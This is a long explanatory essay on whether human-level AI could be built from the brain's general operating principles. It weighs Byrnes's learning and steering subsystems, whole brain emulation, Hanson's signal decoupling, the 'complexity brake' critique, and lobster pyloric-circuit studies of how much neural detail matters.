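# Whether human-level intelligence can be built from a general understanding of how brains work

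## What the question asks

The human brain is a physical organ that lets people learn and do a very wide range of intellectual work. A machine with the same ability would have human-level intelligence, also known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). One proposal for building such a machine is that scientists first work out the brain's operating principles, meaning the learning rules, network layout and training signals that explain how a brain becomes intelligent. Engineers would then write software that runs on the same principles, without copying any particular person's brain. Neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether this could work, and some doubt that it is necessary.

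### Three routes to the software

Building a machine with a mind takes software as well as fast computers. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen and Mark Greaves asked where that software might come from. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and set up a brain-research institute in Seattle; Greaves is a computer scientist. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass all human abilities by about 2045, an event he calls the singularity.

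AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, broke Allen and Greaves's argument into steps in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015). The software for human-level intelligence could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045. They thought brain science had barely begun to explain cognition and faced a "complexity brake", meaning that each step deeper requires more specialised knowledge than the last. To duplicate a brain, researchers would need to know how its parts behave as well as have good scans. AI research looked far from building an equivalent from scratch and did not seem to be speeding up.

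AI Impacts found the argument incomplete. Its conclusion depends on rates of progress, which Allen and Greaves described only qualitatively, and slow progress toward a distant goal does not by itself show that a field will miss a particular date. Their view of building intelligence from scratch has also held up less well than the rest of their argument. They wrote a year before a neural network called AlexNet transformed image recognition, and long before large language models.

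The proposal to build from operating principles is a modified version of the route of scientific understanding. Allen and Greaves wrote that Kurzweil's timetable required much faster progress in understanding "every facet of the human brain". Supporters of the proposal reply that builders don't need to understand most of those facets.

Forecasts of human-level AI depend on the answer. If building it requires a complete account of the brain, it must wait for a science that may take many decades or longer to develop. If a modest set of principles is enough, the wait depends on fewer discoveries, and the last of them could come with little warning. If engineers can build it without help from neuroscience, the state of brain science is almost useless for predicting when it will arrive.

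### The parts of a brain

Neurons are cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum essay written with the help of an AI model, puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, or about 2,000 synapses for each neuron. Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) gives rounder figures of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, while Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* allows for up to a quadrillion synapses. Nobody's argument depends on the difference. The brain fills a little over a litre and runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb.

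Synapses change with experience, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Some changes fade within seconds and others last for hours. Over days and weeks, the brain also grows new synapses and removes old ones. According to Stanford HAI, each synapse must adjust using only what is physically available to it: the activity of the two neurons it joins, the state of nearby synapses, and chemical signals that indicate rewards and errors. In 2018, Stanford HAI described finding the rules that synapses follow as an open problem. A statement of the brain's operating principles would have to include those rules.

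The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, with a broadly similar six-layered structure across most of its area. People rely on it for perception, language and planning. The hippocampus, which supports memory for events and places, and the basal ganglia, which help to select actions, lie beneath it. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, fine-tunes skilled movement. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord and maintains breathing and heartbeat, and the hypothalamus regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses this anatomy in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* to separate a "learning subsystem", chiefly the cortex and other parts that learn, from a mostly innate "steering subsystem" in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

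### A learning algorithm and what it learns

Much of the debate depends on a distinction that is easiest to see in a small artificial network. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) describes a network that identifies handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey dots, so the network receives 784 brightness values. These go to a middle layer of artificial neurons, which send their results to ten output neurons, one for each digit. Every connection has a number called its weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes on a function of the total. The ten outputs are probabilities, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest probability.

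Suppose the middle layer has 100 neurons. The network then has 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 weights. They start out as random numbers, and at first the answers are guesses. Training consists of one step, repeated over tens of thousands of labelled images. The program computes an error *E*, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct label, and then changes every weight *w* according to the rule

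*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here ∂*E*/∂*w* is how fast the error rises as the weight increases, and *η* is a small number that sets the step size. Each weight therefore moves a little in the direction that reduces the error.

The rule, the layout of the layers and the measure of error make up the learning algorithm, which fits on a page. The 79,400 trained numbers are the learned content. If an engineer runs the same algorithm on ten kinds of clothing instead of digits, it produces a different set of numbers.

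Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that we understand how a neural network learns much better than we understand what it has learned. In under 100 lines of code, a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can follow every line. After training, the network's knowledge is held in millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and run any experiment they like, but nobody can explain compactly how the weights distinguish a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains are similar, in that the rules of development and learning may be far easier to understand than the results. For example, adults have learned that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, and no short formula would generate this knowledge.

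Byrnes draws the same contrast in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*. He uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a human-level system that uses the brain's principles of learning and cognition. He loosely compares understanding the brain well enough to build such a system with knowing how to train a ConvNet, a standard type of image-recognition network. He considers fully understanding the brain dramatically harder.

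The comparison has limits. The 100 lines rely on large existing software libraries, and evolution may have built far more into a newborn brain than an engineer builds into an untrained network. Lillicrap and Kording offer the extension to brains as an analogy, which cannot show how long the brain's list of rules is.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), gave researchers a second way to specify the kind of understanding they want. He held that a full explanation of any information-processing device has three levels. One of his examples was a cash register. The top level explains what the machine computes and why. It adds prices because a customer should pay their sum, and the same amount whatever order the goods arrive in. The middle level describes the procedure, such as adding the digits from right to left and carrying the tens. The bottom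 level describes what physically carries out the procedure, which could be toothed wheels, a silicon chip, or a shopkeeper with a pencil.

An engineer who understands the upper two levels can build a working register out of new parts without having studied the wheels. Supporters of building from operating principles hope to treat the brain this way. They want to know what the brain computes and by what procedure, and to set aside the implementation details of how cells and molecules carry out that procedure.

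With a brain, though, researchers do not know in advance which details are part of the procedure and which are only the material that carries it out. Artificial networks represent a synapse with a single number. Stanford HAI notes that a synapse in the hippocampus contains a reaction network of hundreds of kinds of molecule, and that theoretical studies suggest this complexity may be essential to learning and memory. If so, some of the chemistry is part of the procedure, and a builder would have to reproduce its effects, though not necessarily its molecules.

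### Copying one brain

Whole brain emulation is the most developed approach to duplicating a brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) defines it as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves essentially like the original. It differs at nearly every step from building intelligence on the brain's operating principles.

| | Building from operating principles | Whole brain emulation |
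|---|---|---|
| What researchers measure | Enough about brains in general to infer how they learn | The cells and connections of one brain, plus recordings of how such cells behave |
| What they must understand | Why the brain's design produces intelligence | How each kind of part responds and changes |
| What they get | A new mind, which must still learn about the world | A copy of a person, with most of that person's memories and skills |

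The necessary measurements are very hard to make. Experts at a 2007 workshop that Sandberg and Bostrom drew on broadly agreed that a scan would have to resolve details of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres throughout the brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that the cost of mapping a neuron and its connections had fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that price, a human map would still cost more than $8 trillion. Researchers would also need recordings of living activity, and no method yet captures every spike from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

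People who want to emulate brains hope to need less theory. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. They think it entirely possible that researchers could gain the first kind of knowledge for a whole brain and run the model successfully without knowing how intelligence arises from it.

They also concede that emulation cannot succeed "without some functional understanding", which is close to Allen and Greaves's objection. Researchers need theories to decide which data matter and to test whether a model is working. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* makes the point by separating two tasks. The first is scanning, which it compares to reading out the weights of an artificial network. The second is finding the rules by which neurons compute and change, without which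 even a perfect scan is useless. The rules for slow changes, over hours and days, are the hardest to find, because the high-resolution methods destroy the tissue and so can image each synapse only once.

The roundworm *C. elegans* supports this objection somewhat. It has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades, yet they still cannot faithfully emulate the whole animal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a central unsolved problem is which biological details an emulation requires. The worm is evidence against the idea that a wiring diagram is nearly enough, but it is weaker evidence against building from operating principles, since someone who wants to know how a cortex learns does not need to reproduce the behaviour of every cell in a worm.

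The two approaches can overlap. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's lesser goals is a "species generic" emulation, which would have the full human capacity to learn but not the identity of any particular person. It would be a new mind, but its makers might still be unable to explain it.

### Three meanings of "impossible"

Critics of the proposal make claims of very different strength. Calling it impossible in principle means that no computer could ever do it, however fast it was and however long its builders worked. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly assume the opposite, that a computer can compute whatever the brain does, or at least whatever affects behaviour. They add that this would not guarantee that the computation is feasible.

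Some people call the project impossible in practice. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that the board game Go allows about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games. A computer could check them all in principle, but no real computer ever will. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the computation needed to solve it grows too fast with the problem's size for any realistic machine. Programs nevertheless beat the best human players at Go without checking every game. An argument that the project would take too much computation therefore has to cover the methods a builder would actually use.

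Allen and Greaves made a weaker claim than either of these. They supposed that the singularity "might one day occur" but expected it to be very far off.

Critics also differ over what cannot be done. In *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre asked 12 leading neuroscientists that question, and most suggested that we may never understand it completely. The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience* gives reasons for such pessimism. Complete understanding would require that knowledge about the brain be finite and that scientists have both access to it and the means to understand it. A person could accept this and still expect engineers to learn enough to build a mind, just as they now train networks whose weights they cannot explain.

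Byrnes and others hold that the brain's operating principles are enough to build human-level intelligence and that people can find them. Allen and Greaves hold that the brain's complexity will delay any such effort for a very long time, and some critics think it will prevent the effort from ever succeeding. A more radical group argues that no computer can model a human mind, or that no feasible process of learning could produce one. Many AI developers think that understanding the brain is unnecessary because engineers can reach human-level intelligence by their own methods. Advocates of emulation would copy the brain's details first and explain how it works later.

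## The case that the operating principles are enough

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes begins his case for building from operating principles by conceding a major point to the pessimists. He says brains probably do some useful things in ways that nobody will ever untangle in practice, and he compares them to an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson described in 1996. Thompson used random variation and selection to arrange 37 logic gates on a reconfigurable chip, and the winning circuit did a job that seemed impossible for so few parts. Some of its transistors did not work as on/off switches. Stray electrical effects seemed to matter, the circuit ran differently on supposedly identical chips, and Thompson did not try to explain how it worked.

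Byrnes thinks a neuron's main job may be to turn incoming signals into outgoing pulses, but that it probably also has dozens of side effects, any of which evolution may have put to use. To explain everything a brain circuit does, researchers might have to measure mechanical stress on cell membranes, or simulate hundreds of interacting parts that have no simpler description. Byrnes thinks someone building a human-level intelligence can ignore most of this detail.

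### From a useful circuit to a program

Byrnes starts from natural selection. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so if a circuit helps an animal, there should be an explanation of what the circuit does and why that helps. People can find this explanation without knowing how the cells carry out the function, then write ordinary code that does the same useful thing. The biology may be as strange as Thompson's chip, but Byrnes thinks the useful part of how the circuit's outputs depend on its inputs can't be that complicated.

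He is most confident of this for the cortex. In his view, the cortex learns patterns in its inputs, outputs and rewards, builds a predictive model from them, and uses the model to choose actions that bring more reward. If some odd feature of cortical circuitry is useful, it must improve the predictions, the model or the search for good actions. So researchers know roughly what kind of explanation to look for.

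Byrnes is much less sure about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks a useful circuit does not always have a use that people can state. If an instinct helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in another 499, natural selection would have favoured it, but it would have no tidy purpose or simple specification.

A task can also be easy to state and very hard to program. Programmers spent decades writing rules for tasks such as naming the animal in a photograph, with little success. Byrnes's best-known example avoids this difficulty because anyone who can describe the circuit's output can also produce it.

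### Thirty neurons in a lobster

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives rhythmic movements in the foregut of crabs and lobsters. Neuroscientists like studying it because it has few cells and a regular output. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Prinz, Bucher and Marder, 2004) gives a simplified account of one of its patterns, the pyloric rhythm.

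One neuron fires in regular bursts. Electrical connections tie it to two others, and these three act as the pacemaker. Each pacemaker burst inhibits the remaining cells, one "LP" neuron and five to eight "PY" neurons. When the inhibition wears off, those cells rebound with bursts. The LP neuron normally rebounds first, partly because the pacemaker inhibits the two types with different strengths and speeds. The LP and PY neurons also inhibit each other. The result is a repeating cycle in which the pacemaker fires, then LP, then PY.

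In recordings from 99 lobsters, the cycle lasted 1.509 seconds on average. The other averages from those recordings are enough to write a program that reproduces the pattern. Let *φ* be the fraction of the current cycle that has passed at time *t*, where "mod" gives the remainder after division:

*φ* = (*t* mod 1.509) / 1.509

| Neurons | When the program switches them on |
|---|---|
| Pacemaker | *φ* below 0.385 |
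| LP | *φ* from 0.533 to 0.797 |
| PY | *φ* above 0.758, or below 0.106 (the burst runs into the next cycle) |

Byrnes says of such a rhythm, "I can do that in one line of Python", a common programming language.

Explaining how the cells do it has proved far harder. Byrnes quotes *The Idea of the Brain*, by the science historian Matthew Cobb, on the work of Eve Marder's group. The group has a wiring diagram of the ganglion, but after decades of electrical recording, cell biology and computer modelling, researchers still cannot fully explain how even some small parts of it work. In 1980 the neuroscientist Allen Selverston asked, in a much-discussed article, whether such circuits can be understood at all. Cobb thinks the situation has only become more complex since. The same neuron can show very different activity in different animals, and it can change its composition and function over time.

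Cobb describes similar trouble with the insect-detecting cells in a frog's retina. Researchers have argued for over half a century about which of two models describes these cells, and a 2017 wiring diagram of the fruit fly's motion-detecting circuitry did not settle the question. Byrnes says he has not checked Cobb's references.

The ganglion supports Byrnes's argument, though the contrast is less stark than he makes it. The timer above reproduces one pattern under one set of conditions. Prinz and colleagues point out that the living circuit produces many different patterns when chemicals called neuromodulators act on it, and a full replacement would have to include those. That would take more than a line of code, but still far less than a model of every cell. Researchers also understand the mechanism in outline. A paragraph is enough to describe the pacemaker, inhibition and rebound, and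 an engineer could build a working circuit from that description. But researchers often can't say why one particular combination of cell properties produces the rhythm and another does not.

Cobb also criticises the model neurons that computer scientists use. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) quotes him calling the original one, by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems. Byrnes could agree without weakening his case. Networks built from later versions of those unrealistic neurons have learned to recognise photographs, so parts very different from biological neurons can perform at least some of the same useful functions.

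### Does reasoning have a short description?

A rhythm is an unusually favourable example. A request for a program that draws sound conclusions from what it knows would not include a method for doing so. A list of everything an adult uses in reasoning, including facts and habits of thought, would be enormous.

Byrnes avoids that list by asking the builder to describe only the brain's learning algorithm, not what an adult has learned with it. His case depends on whether that algorithm has a manageable description.

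In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), the second post in his series on brain-like AGI, Byrnes argues that an algorithm able to learn many unrelated subjects has to rely on regularities that hold nearly everywhere. For example, patterns tend to recur, and things are often made of other things. He thinks algorithms built on such broad facts "kinda have to be simple".

His other reason is that people invented quantum mechanics. Nothing in our ancestors' lives resembled it, so the brain cannot have evolved a special tool for it. Byrnes can imagine a learner with simple, general principles eventually inventing it, but not a hugely complicated contraption of special-purpose parts.

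The example of quantum mechanics is good evidence that human learning is general, but weaker evidence that the algorithm is short. A learner might depend on fifty components, each useful across many subjects, and fail if an engineer left out five. The physicists also had centuries of mathematics to build on, so their achievement was partly the work of a society.

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes responds to critics who say that intelligence belongs to whole bodies and whole societies, so a brain on a chip would not have it. On societies, he replies that people built language and science from nothing, and that a large group of machines with the same algorithms could cooperate in the same way. On bodies, he cites as a counterexample the author and poet Christopher Nolan, who had quadriplegia all his life. If some aspect of having a body turned out to matter, he thinks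 programmers could supply it with a robot, a simulated body or virtual hormones. His replies answer the claim that such machines could never work, but they also lengthen the list of things a builder might have to get right.

### The learning subsystem and the steering subsystem

Byrnes asks what a builder would need from each of his two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which he puts at more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume, learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are no more useful than chance at first and become useful through experience. A blank flash drive learns from scratch in the same sense, since it holds nothing useful until someone writes to it.

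A cortex that learns from scratch can still have much innate structure. Byrnes lists innate rules for changing connections, rules for producing outputs, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as the speed of learning in each area. Even a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts would count, he says, so learning from scratch does not by itself make the builder's job small. Byrnes also believes that every part of the cortex runs a broadly similar algorithm, which would make the job much smaller, but he says his argument does not depend on this.

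In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the third post in the series, Byrnes compares the steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, to a company's tax software because both contain many specific rules. Some of the brain's rules produce actions directly, such as goosebumps in response to cold. Others send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks these signals are the main reason squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn to seek status, even though their cortexes run vaguely similar algorithms.

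The two subsystems even process vision separately. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's view is often a bird of prey, and mice have an innate circuit that makes them run from it. The genome could not build this circuit out of the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will respond to the shape. The superior colliculus, a separate structure in the brainstem, detects the shape instead.

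Byrnes sorts the steering subsystem's contents by whether general intelligence depends on them. He thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential, at least early in training, because a learner that knows nothing has no other reason to explore. Curiosity alone might lead it to study cloud shapes forever, so it may also need a drive to attend to people and language. It may need signals that help set up the learning network too. He admits he doesn't really know which parts are essential.

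| Part of the brain's design | Would a builder need it, on Byrnes's view? |
|---|---|
| Learning rules, output rules and large-scale layout of the learning subsystem | Yes, though builders could copy much of the layout from published anatomy, and some of it may only speed up learning |
| What a particular adult has learned | No, because the machine would learn for itself |
| Curiosity, attention to people and speech, and signals that help to organise the network | Probably |
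| Hunger, fear of spiders, aesthetic tastes and social instincts | No |

Byrnes defends the last row by pointing to people whose social instincts differ. High-functioning sociopaths can understand science and make elaborate plans, and anyone would call a machine with their abilities an AGI. People with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala, also have emotional lives that differ from the average and from each other's, and they all have general intelligence. But none of these people lacks social instincts altogether, so the examples show that general intelligence is possible with a range of social instincts, not that it would develop without any. Byrnes also considers the freedom to leave out social instincts dangerous, since a machine without the instincts behind human kindness could be highly capable and indifferent to people.

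Byrnes thinks building an adequate steering subsystem may take only a few attempts, or may be "super hard". Adam Marblestone, in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, emphasizes this part of the problem more. He thinks AI researchers have largely mastered network layouts and learning rules, and that neuroscience can still contribute most on training signals. Marblestone also describes circuits that a builder would probably need to connect the two subsystems. Byrnes, who calls them Thought Assessors, proposes that they learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do, and so attach learned concepts to innate reactions. This would explain how a person can feel shame after a mistake in front of an admired scientist, even though no innate circuit can contain the concept of a scientist. The human brain may have hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors.

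Evidence from cell types and infant development supports the division. Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if those regions hold many specialised rules and the cortex holds a more generic learner. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control a newborn's eye, face, head or limb movements, and gains this control slowly over the first year and beyond.

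He also points to the cerebellum's granule cells, tiny neurons that number about 50 billion in an adult. They appear to mix incoming signals randomly at a small scale. If so, the cells that receive these mixtures must learn which ones matter before they can do anything useful with them.

Many researchers reject the picture. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised innate modules. Others compare evolution to a first round of training, which would leave the cortex with useful abilities before experience begins. If either group is right, a builder would also have to recover some of that innate content. Byrnes says he is confident mostly because his assumptions have helped him explain other facts about the brain. That is a reasonable way to choose what to work on, but he judges for himself which explanations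 succeed. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

### Why a worm might be harder

Because of the division between the subsystems, Byrnes expects the principles of human intelligence to be far easier to understand than those of the whole nervous system of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons.

The comparison depends on what has to be explained. Researchers can name the abilities they want to explain in human intelligence, such as holding a conversation or inventing technology, and ignore whatever does not contribute to them. To explain everything a worm's nervous system does for the worm, they would have to find every way it helps the worm survive and reproduce. A property of a single neuron might be an accident, or it might protect the worm in a situation that arises once in five generations, and an experimenter would have little hope of telling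 which.

One reader objected that Byrnes was using "key operating principles" in two senses. Byrnes clarified that he was comparing an identifiable set of human abilities with the complete specification of a worm. If researchers had to explain everything about both nervous systems, the human one would be far harder. The comparison is still useful for separating the two goals, and Byrnes uses that distinction to explain why he disagrees with neuroscientists who expect the study of the brain to take centuries. He thinks many of them mean a complete account, and he agrees that a complete account would take that long. He calls his belief that people already vaguely understand how the cortex produces intelligence a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling".

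### Hanson on signals and physical detail

The economist Robin Hanson argues from engineering that most of the brain's physical detail should not matter. In *Signal Mappers Decouple*, he defines a signal processor as a system designed to maintain some intended relation between its inputs and outputs. Any such system has vastly more physical properties than the few that carry its signals. A radio, for example, has a temperature, a weight and countless tiny vibrations. If these could easily disturb the signals, the radio would be useless, so a good design keeps the signals separate from them, which Hanson calls decoupling. He says evolution has had millions of years to shape brains to process signals and should have achieved the same separation.

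To replace a signal processor, one therefore needs to identify only the properties that carry signals and how each part transforms those signals. As evidence, Hanson cites the 200,000 people who already used artificial ears, which do not simulate the physics of a natural ear. He adds that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with the chemicals neurons use to signal.

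In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson defended whole brain emulation, telling Horgan that engineers would need to understand how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the arrangement works at higher levels. Byrnes wants nearly the opposite, to understand the higher levels without the cells. Decoupling would let people emulating a brain use simple models of cells, and it would reassure people building from Byrnes's kind of understanding that the learning procedure doesn't depend on a lot of chemistry nobody has noticed.

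In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, the technology writer Timothy Lee (2011) raised a good objection to the artificial-ear example. Engineers had known how to turn sound into electrical signals for more than a century, and they started with that function and built a new device to perform it. Nobody has a comparable specification for the brain. Lee also thought that detailed knowledge of the parts often isn't enough to predict the whole in practice, and gave protein folding as an example. Hanson replied that proteins, like the weather, did not evolve to process signals. The example is also dated now, because in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold, a neural network, predicted the shapes of many proteins with accuracy close to that of laboratory measurements, without simulating how they fold.

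Lee's objection applies to copying a brain without understanding it, and he was more hopeful about building AI from an understanding of the brain. He told a reader that if strong AI ever arrives, it will come from "a high-level understanding of how the brain works", which programmers would then implement from scratch in more conventional software. Byrnes and Lee agree on this point.

A writer for Econlib (2012) made the more basic complaint that Hanson's theories of the mind as a signal processor are only tautologies. If anything that responds to its surroundings counts as a signal processor, calling the mind one explains nothing. But the claim about decoupling has content, because experimenters can test it by changing a physical property of a nervous system and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

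Byrnes's own example raises a harder problem for Hanson, because Thompson's circuit processed signals without being decoupled from its surroundings. Selection had exploited stray effects that a human designer would have suppressed. Hanson could answer that the circuit worked differently on another chip as a result, whereas an animal's brain has to keep working through growth, illness and injury. That answer is plausible for brains in general, but it cannot establish which of a neuron's many side effects carry signals. The evidence from drugs is mixed for the same reason. People tolerate moderate doses well enough to function, but the changes in their moods and perceptions show that the chemistry matters for something.

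### What differences between brains can show

No two people have the same brain wiring, yet nearly everyone reaches human-level intelligence. If two people of ordinary intelligence differ in some detail, intelligence cannot depend on that detail having one exact value. This suggests that a builder can ignore many measurements of the brain.

Some of the variation is extreme. Infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and Byrnes notes that people have lived independently and held jobs without a cerebellum. Even genetically identical fruit flies differ in how certain cells connect in a region used for learning, so a fly's genes cannot specify all of its wiring exactly.

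Prinz and colleagues tested how far such differences can go in a model of the lobster's pyloric circuit. They reduced it to three model neurons, with the pacemaker as one unit and the PY cells as another. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of the LP neuron and six of the PY neuron, which gave 150 combinations. Seven synapses joined the neurons. Four of these could take any of five strengths and three could take any of six, from no connection at all to one strong enough to dominate the receiving cell. The number of possible circuits was therefore

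150 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

and the researchers simulated all of them.

About 20 per cent, or 4,047,375 circuits, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test. They measured 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, and accepted a circuit only if every feature fell within two standard deviations of the average in the 99 lobsters. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the maximum strength. The exception was the connection from LP to PY, which was almost always weak, as it is in real lobsters. Even among circuits whose rhythms differed from a chosen example by less than 10 per cent on every feature, most synapses varied over the full range.

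So very different circuits can produce nearly the same output. But almost 98 per cent of the circuits failed the stricter test, and many of these had the same neurons or synapse strengths as circuits that passed. Each value could vary widely as long as it was compatible with the others.

An earlier study from Marder's group, *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002), shows how this can mislead someone who builds from measurements. Neuroscientists often measure a type of neuron in many animals and put the average values into a model. To test this practice, the researchers made 2,000 model neurons and gave each one random amounts of five kinds of ion channel, the pores that let charged atoms through a cell's membrane. Of these, 164 fired exactly one spike in each burst. A neuron built from the average values of those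 164 fired three spikes per burst.

The explanation is that a neuron needs enough sodium current to start a second spike and enough potassium current to reset the membrane after the first. Almost all the one-spike neurons were short of one or the other. In the study's units, one had a sodium value of 400 and a potassium value of 20, while another had 50 and 100. The average neuron had 283 and 38, enough of both for a second spike. On a graph of the two values, the one-spike neurons form an L shape, and their average falls in the empty space inside the bend. Averaging did work for neurons that fired several spikes.

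The result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to assemble a brain from typical values. It is less of a problem for the proposal to build from principles, because a short rule describes the one-spike neurons well: keep the sodium value or the potassium value low. An engineer who knew the rule could make as many working neurons as she liked. But researchers had to know both values in the same cell to find the rule. Separate measurements in different animals would have shown only that each value tends to be low.

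Animals also need a way to find combinations that work. Theory and experiment indicate that neurons adjust their own ion channels and synapses to maintain a target level of excitation, according to *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010). If brains generally work this way, they share a procedure for finding good values, and that procedure is one of the operating principles.

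The simulations don't establish how much real circuits vary. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a large database of models can show that animals use such different values. Prinz and colleagues themselves call their circuits semi-realistic and note that requiring them to respond properly to neuromodulators might rule out many of them. Some kinds of detail also matter more than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study of 100 different models of the same rhythm, found that the circuits tolerated changes in their synapses better than changes in the neurons themselves.

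Variation between people is also limited as evidence, because it can show that a detail is unnecessary for intelligence only if people differ in that detail. Ordinary human brains all have the same kinds of neuron, much the same long-distance connections and the same basic chemistry, so comparing them cannot show whether intelligence depends on those features.

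## The case that the brain is too complex to understand or to run

A builder who follows Byrnes has to decide which features of the brain to leave out. Comparing healthy people cannot settle most of those decisions, because their brains have so many features in common. Critics expect many of these shared features to matter. Some conclude that scientists will not understand them for a very long time. Others argue that even if scientists did, no affordable computer would be fast enough to run them.

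### The complexity brake

Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 relies on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technology improves exponentially. Allen and Greaves replied in October 2011 that this law describes past trends and is not a law of physics, so it could stop holding at any time. They thought that even if it held for hardware, the software required "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", so the date would depend on brain science.

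They had two reasons to expect brain science to be slow. One was that discovery is irregular. Neuroscience, like fusion and cancer research, advances through long stretches of laboratory work and occasional insights that nobody can schedule. AI Impacts lists their examples, which include the discoveries that use can strengthen synapses for long periods and that cells in the cortex form columns. Sometimes a new theory also forces researchers to revise what they thought was settled.

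Allen and Greaves's other reason was the complexity brake. In a passage that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quoted, they wrote that researchers find more variation between neurons the closer they look, so the brain's structure gets harder to understand as they learn more. A memory chip contains billions of identical transistors, so an engineer who understands one understands them all. Allen and Greaves thought that understanding one brain circuit doesn't explain the others in this way, because evolution and experience have refined each one separately.

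Kurzweil replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He did not think it mattered that his law was not a law of physics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely, and he thought technological progress was similar. He agreed that particular technologies run out of room for improvement. When vacuum tubes did, engineers moved to something else.

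Kurzweil replied that the complexity brake argument mistakes the details for the whole. Engineers building an artificial pancreas do not need to simulate every structure inside every islet cell, the kind of cell that releases insulin. They can study one islet cell thoroughly, work out what it does, and apply that description to a large group of them. Researchers were already testing artificial pancreases that worked this way. Kurzweil acknowledged that the brain has far more variety than the pancreas, but he thought it was also hugely repetitive, with about a billion pattern-recognising units in the cortex and billions of repeated patterns in the cerebellum. He also argued that the genome is too small to specify every circuit individually.

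Lee's objection to the artificial ear applies to the pancreas too. Physiologists already knew that an islet cell releases more insulin when blood sugar rises, and an engineer can write that down as a curve. But Kurzweil's billion pattern recognisers are only a hypothesis about what the cortex does. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that set the two articles side by side, warned him not to confuse the cerebellum with the rest of the brain. The warning is reasonable, because the cerebellum has the most obviously repetitive wiring and some people live without one.

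Kurzweil argued more convincingly that researchers should learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's modules connect, then use what they learn to guide the design of AI. He denied that he wanted to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding it. The complexity brake threatens his plan only if the design needs the details that researchers keep discovering.

The biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb made a version of the argument that has the same problem in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (Loeb, 2015). He compared AI to space travel. While engineers went from propeller planes to rockets, astronomers discovered that the universe was far larger than anyone had thought, so the edge of the known universe receded faster than the rockets improved. Similarly, he expects that by the time engineers can build electronic neurons that match today's knowledge, neuroscientists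 will be studying subtler details that nobody has yet observed.

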